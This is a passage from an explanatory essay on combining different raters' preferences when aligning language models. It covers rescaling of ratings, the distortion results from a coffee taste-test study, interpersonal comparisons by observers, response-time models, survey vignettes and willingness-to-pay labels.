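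The paper itself proposes asking each rater for the probability that she would prefer one system's output to another's. This method recovered all five of the preferences the researchers expected, such as larger versions of GPT-3 over smaller ones, while ordinary ratings recovered two. The probabilities are easy to average because they are already on a common scale. But as in a vote, a rater who slightly but reliably prefers one system counts as much as a rater who strongly prefers it.

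Averaging raw scores also lets raters choose their own influence. Someone who scores two responses 1 and 5 affects the comparison four times as much as someone who scores them 3 and 4. Park and colleagues note that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to gain influence. Others may avoid extreme scores out of politeness or habit.

A recent experiment shows how much results can depend on the way ratings are converted to utilities. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, asked whether a system could serve people better by using information about the groups they belong to. They used data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set some respondents aside to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. They turned each rating r into a utility of (r − 1)/4 and did not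 rescale anyone's ratings individually.

The researchers trained the learning methods on simulated comparisons rather than on the ratings themselves. They generated one comparison between two coffees for each person in the training data. The coffee that person had rated higher won, and a coin toss settled ties. The researchers then used other people's ratings to measure how well each method did for six overlapping groups, including women, people aged 45 or over, and the whole sample. For each group, they calculated the method's distortion relative to the best fixed mixture of coffees. They took the worst of the six figures in each run and averaged these worst figures over many runs.

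| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Their method, which can serve different groups differently | 1.08 |
| Equal chances of all four coffees, with no learning | 1.12 |
| Their method without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning, one mixture for everybody | 1.28 |

The two methods that learned a single mixture for everybody did worse on this measure than no learning. They raised average utility across the whole sample but lowered it for several of the smaller groups. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory, partly because they had looked at the coffee data before choosing the groups. Using group information also helped when they added noise to the comparisons, and in a second study whose ratings came from a language model playing different characters.

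The figures depend on the formula (r − 1)/4. It treats a rating of 5 as the same level of enjoyment for everybody and each step as the same gain, so adding its results amounts to summing the raw ratings. The simulated comparisons used only the order of each person's ratings, so stretching one respondent's ratings and compressing another's without changing their order would leave the training data the same but could change the measured distortion.

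The choice of zero for the utility scale also affects the distortion. Suppose we define utility as (r − 1)/4, where r is the rating, and the best mixture gives a group an average utility of 0.64 while a method achieves 0.50. The distortion is then 1.28. If we defined utility as r/5 instead, the same ratings would give 0.712 and 0.60, and the distortion would be about 1.19. We can't tell from the data which formula is right, because people who give a coffee the lowest rating may still enjoy it a little.

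One theoretical result in the same paper depends much less on such choices. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the members of a group share a favourite response, and the system can serve it every time, their method's distortion for that group approaches 1 as the data grow. That response is best for each member, so it has the highest total utility whatever multipliers we apply to their utilities. If Ana belonged to a group that agreed on x, and Ben to one that agreed on y, the developer could give each group its favourite without knowing b.

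## Data that could supply the missing comparisons

When Ana and Ben have to share one response, the developer still needs b, the multiplier for Ben's scores. The most direct way to get it is to ask somebody whether it is better to be Ana receiving one response or Ben receiving another. Harsanyi's observer makes this kind of comparison, but ordinary labels never include it.

### Asking about two people at once

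Suppose Carla takes the observer's role. Ana's fitted scores for w, x, y and z are still 0, 4, 2 and 3.6, and Ben's are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.35. Carla judges that being Ben with w is exactly as good as being Ana with y, and that being Ben with y is exactly as good as being Ana with x. Let c be the constant that brings Ben's rescaled scores to the right level on Ana's scale. If Carla's values are a linear function of each person's scores, her two matches give

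0 × b + c = 2
0.5 × b + c = 4.

So c is 2 and b is 4. Dev also thinks Ben with y is as well off as Ana with x, but he thinks Ben with w is as well off as Ana with z. His equations give a c of 3.6 and a b of 0.8.

| Observer | Ben with w matches | Ben with y matches | b | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Ana with y | Ana with x | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | z |
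| Dev | Ana with z | Ana with x | 0.8 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 3.88 | x |

(The totals leave out c, which adds the same amount to each.)

The matches also avoid the problem of noise. Ben's scores may be close together because he cares little or because he answers inconsistently, but either way b converts them into Ana's units. The developer still has to assume that the gaps between one person's scores are in the right proportions.

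The two judgements must concern different points on Ben's scale. Ben scores w and x equally, so a match for Ben with x would give the same information as the match for Ben with w. Each further rater adds a multiplier and a constant, which two independent matches determine. For 1,000 raters, that requires 1,998 matches, all of which could use Ana as the reference point. A developer who only wants to rank responses by average utility doesn't need the constants. She could ask instead how large a change for Ana would matter as much as Ben's change from w to y, and one such judgement for each of the other 999 raters would be enough.

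With only four responses, Carla will rarely find an exact match, but simple rankings still narrow the range. If she ranks being Ben with w above being Ana with y but below being Ana with z, then c lies between 2 and 3.6. Lotteries can supply intermediate values if the scores are also VNM utilities, since an even chance of being Ana with x or Ana with y is then worth 3. If Carla's own answers vary, the developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to them as well. This takes one more judgement in total, because Carla's noise scale is another unknown.

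Another comparison can test the assumption of linearity. Carla's figures put Ben with z at 2 + 4 × 0.35 = 3.4 on Ana's scale, slightly below Ana with z at 3.6. If Carla says she would rather be Ben with z than Ana with z, either she has made a mistake or her values are nonlinear, as Grant and colleagues allow.

Carla and Dev have different winners, but both rank z above y, because z has the higher total for every b below about 10.7. They disagree only about x and z, whose order reverses at b = 1.14. Adler's definition allows comparisons of well-being differences to be incomplete, so a developer who followed him could rule out y and leave x and z unranked.

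If comparisons between people are estimates of a fact, as Harsanyi thought, telling both observers more about Ben's circumstances should reduce their remaining disagreement over the value of b. The developer could then treat the differences as measurement error and average them. The geometric mean of 4 and 0.8 is about 1.8, which selects z. Unlike the ordinary mean, it doesn't depend on whose scores she chose to rescale. But if Carla and Dev know the same facts about Ben and still disagree, they are probably giving different moral weight to the same stakes. Averaging is then a compromise between their views, and the developer has to justify her choice of observers.

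Wulf Gaertner's surveys of students in the 1990s came close to this design. One question described a society that could spend money on helping a disabled person or on educating a gifted child. It included a ranking of how well off each would be under each policy, and the students chose a policy. Because Gaertner supplied the ranking of extended alternatives, the answers show how people use such rankings but not how they would form them. A developer would have to ask raters to make the rankings, and Adler's objections suggest asking who would be better off, not whom the observer would rather be.

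### More choices from each rater

Most researchers have looked for the missing information in the choices each rater makes for herself. A smaller step is to record when two labels come from the same person. Suppose we compare two populations in which everybody labels the pair twice. In the first, which we considered earlier, 70 percent of raters have a gap of +1 in favour of x and 30 percent have a gap of −4. In the second, half have a gap of +1.69 and half have a gap of −1.45.

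| Population | x both times | y both times | One of each | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | 37.4% | 34.0% | 28.6% | −0.50 |
| 50% at +1.69, 50% at −1.45 | 37.4% | 34.0% | 28.6% | +0.12 |

The labels are the same in both populations, but the observer should choose y in one and x in the other. A third label from each rater would distinguish the populations, because 27 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second would pick x three times. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of labels per rater, some pair of populations produces identical data but has averages of opposite sign.

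A pair of labels from one person can still improve the pooled fit. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use such pairs to estimate how much the gap varies between raters, and then correct the predicted share of labels for x to

σ(m) + ½σ″(m) × V,

where m is the average gap, V is its variance and σ″ measures the curvature of the logistic function. In their simulation with three types of rater, standard training favoured responses midway between the types' tastes, and the correction moved the trained model towards the responses with the highest average utility. The formula is an approximation that ignores everything about the distribution except its mean and variance.

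Shirali and colleagues get an exact result from a more demanding design, in which a rater of every type labels the same pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. A single rater's odds of choosing x over y are e^gap. If the raters choose independently, the chance that they all pick x divided by the chance that they all pick y is the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of their gaps. With seven raters like Ana and three like Ben, the sum is 7 − 12 = −5, and dividing by ten gives the correct average of −0.5. But these ten people would agree only about once in 10,000 attempts, so almost all their labels would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when there are more than three types, methods that train the language model directly on the labels and converge on the right answer cannot avoid this waste. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each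 type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels.

They also prove that a weighted average is the only way of combining rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the labels. This excludes maximin, because the labels don't determine the constant added to each type's reward. But the proof assumes that the relation between reward gaps and choice probabilities is known and the same for all raters. If raters' noise scales differ by unknown amounts, the labels don't determine the multipliers either, and the weighted average is no better defined than maximin.

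A developer can also ask raters for the best of three responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) assumes that raters' utilities follow a joint bell curve and proves that best-of-three choices identify the average utility of each response and how the utilities of different responses vary together, while pairwise choices do not. This helps describe a population, since it can show that people who like short answers also tend to like blunt ones. But a rater would pick the same response out of three if all their utilities were ten times as large. The average can be identified because the assumed bell curve rules out most ways of multiplying some people's utilities and not others'.

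Other results concern how common each type of rater is. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives conditions under which choices identify these shares, and shows that data from several occasions can also identify how each type randomises. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels can be insufficient when the population contains hidden groups, and that developers then need three-way comparisons or other richer feedback. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that forcing people to choose can hide indifference. An even split may come from two opposed camps or from raters who don't mind either way, and a "no preference" button would help to tell them apart. With enough of this data, a developer might know that exactly 30 percent of raters are like Ben, but she would still not know whether Ben was a precise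 judge with a mild preference or had a great deal at stake.

### Response times

People who care more about a choice often make it faster. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people infer the strength of one another's preferences from this speed, even while bargaining. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this link using the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions.

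In this model, a rater's impression starts at zero and drifts towards the response she prefers, with random fluctuations along the way. The drift speed, v, is her utility difference between the responses. She chooses x if the impression reaches +b first and y if it reaches −b first. Here b represents her caution, not Ben's multiplier. Her log-odds of choosing x are 2bv, so her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Her average response time is b × tanh(bv)/v, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

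Labels alone determine only the product of b and v, but response times can separate the two, as the rival accounts of Ben's 1.8 percent show.

| Account of Ben | Drift v | Boundary b | Chance that Ben picks x | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He cares a great deal | −2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| He cares little but decides carefully | −0.25 | 8 | 1.8% | 30.8 |

Ben takes 64 times as long on the second account, whatever the units of time. If the developer has many timed labels from Ben, she can score each choice as +1 for x or −1 for y and divide his average score by his average time. The result is v/b, a ratio that *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) describes as important in many models of decision making. Together with the product bv from his labels, this ratio determines both v and b.

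Echenique and colleagues show that one timed label from each anonymous rater is enough if all raters have the same boundary. They estimate the boundary mainly from the fastest answers, because drift has had little time to affect those. They then multiply each choice by a weight that is larger for faster answers, so that the average of the weighted choices equals the average drift, whatever the mix of raters. In the 70/30 population with a boundary of 1, raters like Ana take 0.92 units of time on average and raters like Ben take 0.48. The average drift is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, so the developer correctly chooses y. As labels accumulate, the distortion falls to 1, whereas choices alone could not guarantee less than 2.53 in the earlier example.

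One test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, each between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. The benchmark was the average of the preference weights fitted separately to each person, and each method was scored on how closely its estimate matched the benchmark's direction, with 1 as a perfect match. With 5,000 anonymous decisions, the method scored about 0.998, while the ordinary pooled fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, partly because pooling caused little error in this population. The individual fits behind the benchmark used the same noise scale for everyone, so the test could not show whether one participant's unit of utility was worth as much as another's.

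The shared boundary is a strong assumption. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes the boundary as reflecting both the task and the individual. If boundaries differ, Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the lowest one in the population. The method then treats a cautious rater's slow answers as signs of weak preference and gives them hardly any weight. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, which helps only if people within a group are about equally cautious.

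Reading time is also a problem, because a rater who spends two minutes on two long answers may decide in the last five seconds. Echenique and colleagues can subtract a fixed reading time shared by all raters, and they propose treating length as a feature of the response, but they leave reading times that vary between raters to future work.

Even perfect timing data would not settle how Ben's unit compares with Ana's. The model sets the randomness of everyone's wandering impression to 1. Suppose Ben's impressions are twice as random as that, and his drift and boundary are also twice as large. His choices and response times would be the same, though he would care twice as much. Response times can therefore distinguish a cautious rater from a keen one, but they measure keenness only relative to the randomness of each rater's own impressions. A developer who adds up the drifts has to assume that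 this randomness is the same for everyone.

### Stated strength and a shared scale

Raters can also say how much better one response is than the other. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways an earlier study, HelpSteer2-Preference, used these statements. The developer can require a larger gap between the scores when the rater reports a strong preference, or she can multiply that label's loss by the stated strength. If Ana says "much better", which counts as 3, and Ben says "slightly better", which counts as 1, the second method gives Ana's label three times the weight of Ben's.

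Park and colleagues let each rater state a probability distribution over the responses instead of picking one. If a rater reports 73 percent for x and 27 percent for y, that one answer gives a log-odds gap of about 1, which would otherwise take many repeated labels to estimate. They show that, under a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several responses, their rule for combining these reports is equivalent to a rule for combining rewards. The reports are therefore no more comparable between raters than log-odds are.

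In both cases, Ana and Ben may mean different things by the same words or numbers. Survey researchers have the same difficulty with questions about health and happiness, and they deal with it by having everybody rate the same thing. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The respondents also used the same scale to rate several people in short invented stories, or vignettes. One was a man who lacked clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. The Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings than the Mexicans did, yet about 40 percent of the Chinese placed themselves below this man. Once the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their vignette ratings,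 the Mexicans ranked higher.

Two vignettes serve the same purpose as Carla's two matches. Suppose Ana and Ben read about one reader who gets an answer with a spelling mistake and another who gets the wrong dose of a medicine, and rate how much each reader loses. Ana rates the losses 20 and 80, and Ben rates them 50 and 60. If both raters have the same losses in mind, 10 points on Ben's scale equal 60 on Ana's, so a 5-point difference in Ben's ratings of his own responses equals a 30-point difference on Ana's scale.

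King and colleagues state that this correction assumes that everyone understands the person in the vignette to be at the same level, and that people use the scale for themselves as they do for others. The first assumption is reasonable for political influence, which depends on facts such as whether one can vote. It is less secure for feelings. If Ben is placid, he may rate the readers' losses by imagining how he would feel in their place. His vignette ratings would then be close together because his feelings are mild, and the correction would stretch his ratings of himself until his mild feelings appeared as strong as Ana's.

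In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) use calibration questions, which they design to have the same objective answer for every respondent. They found considerable differences in how about 3,350 online participants used the scale, and these differences were related to demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses of well-being but not others. These questions can show whether a rater avoids the ends of a scale, but not how much the rater feels when giving a rating of 60. A developer who relies on them must therefore still assume that people with the same corrected rating are equally well off.

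### Money

Money seems to offer a common unit because a dollar is the same object for Ana and Ben. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 answers. One labeler assigned 6.34 to replacing an error message with a full answer to a question about data structures. Replacing a chatty definition of the nuclear family with a more formal one was worth 0.13. Giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than picking a response.

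The amounts contain information that choices lack. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best model from choices between answers to the same prompt, because such choices don't reveal whether fixing a medical error matters more than improving the style of an answer to another prompt. In one experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model the labeler preferred overall in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3 percent. This is good evidence that the amounts help weigh one prompt against another for the same person.

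Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, which means that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has. To add up the amounts that different people would pay, a developer must also assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ana, who earns $10,000 a month, would pay $4 to get x instead of y, and Ben, who earns $1,000, would pay $1 to get y instead of x. The dollar total is higher for x. But if the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar is worth ten times as much to Ben as to Ana, so his $1 counts for two and a half times as much as her $4. That correction is itself a comparison between Ana and Ben, and the amounts they would pay are not evidence for it.

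Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's dollar amounts by their standard deviation before combining them. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. The theorem applies to one person's preferences, or to a group's if the same constant is used for everyone. Dividing Ana's amounts by one number and Ben's by another changes their relative influence, just as the unit-variance rule did for fitted scores. This reduces the advantage of the rich, but it also removes any difference in how much people care. Whitfill and Slocum report that the combined amounts have a single peak and few extreme values, and take this as a sign that normalization caused no problem overall. But the same shape could appear if one labeler cared five times as much as the others, because the division would already have removed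 that difference.

They say they are trying to learn the developer's own preference between models, not to combine different people's preferences. A developer who does want to combine them would also need to account for the answers being hypothetical, since these labelers never had to pay. Real payments would encourage honesty but make the answers depend more on wealth. Park and colleagues use charges to make truthful reporting each rater's best strategy, and prove that the outcome then maximises total welfare. They too assume quasi-linear utility, so they measure total welfare in units of the charge, but a charge that Ana barely notices may be a serious burden for Ben.

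### Judgements about similar people

Harsanyi expected the worst errors when an observer judges someone from a very different background. Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and John Roemer proposed a way to avoid these errors in *Deducing interpersonal comparisons from local expertise*, a chapter of *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (1991). They assume that each person can compare her own well-being with that of people similar to her, and they combine these local comparisons into a ranking of everybody.

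For raters, this would mean comparing themselves only with people like them, so that no one has to imagine a life very different from their own. Suppose Ana matches her responses with those of Eve, who shares most of her circumstances. Eve does the same with a third rater, Finn, and Finn does the same with Ben. If a unit of Eve's scores is worth 1.6 of Ana's, a unit of Finn's is worth 1.25 of Eve's, and a unit of Ben's is worth 2 of Finn's, then b is 1.6 × 1.25 × 2 = 4, the value Carla reached by comparing Ana and Ben directly.

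A second chain through other people checks the first, because it should give the same b. If it gives 0.8 instead, at least one local judgement is wrong or the people in the two chains are applying different standards.

Errors multiply along a chain, however. If each of the three judgements could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, and all the errors were in the same direction, b could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 6.9. The developer would choose z for any b in that range. With ten links, the range would be about 0.65 to 25, and the developer could end up choosing x, y or z. The errors may well be in the same direction if each person slightly overrates her own stake, though the developer could reduce this bias by asking both people at each link.

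The chain also needs somebody at every link. In the college chatbot example, most raters came from high-income families. If no rater's circumstances lie between theirs and those of the students who need the grant, the developer has to ask someone to compare two very different lives after all. She could recruit more widely to fill the gap, and the new raters would not have to label many responses, since two matches with a neighbour on each side would complete the chain.
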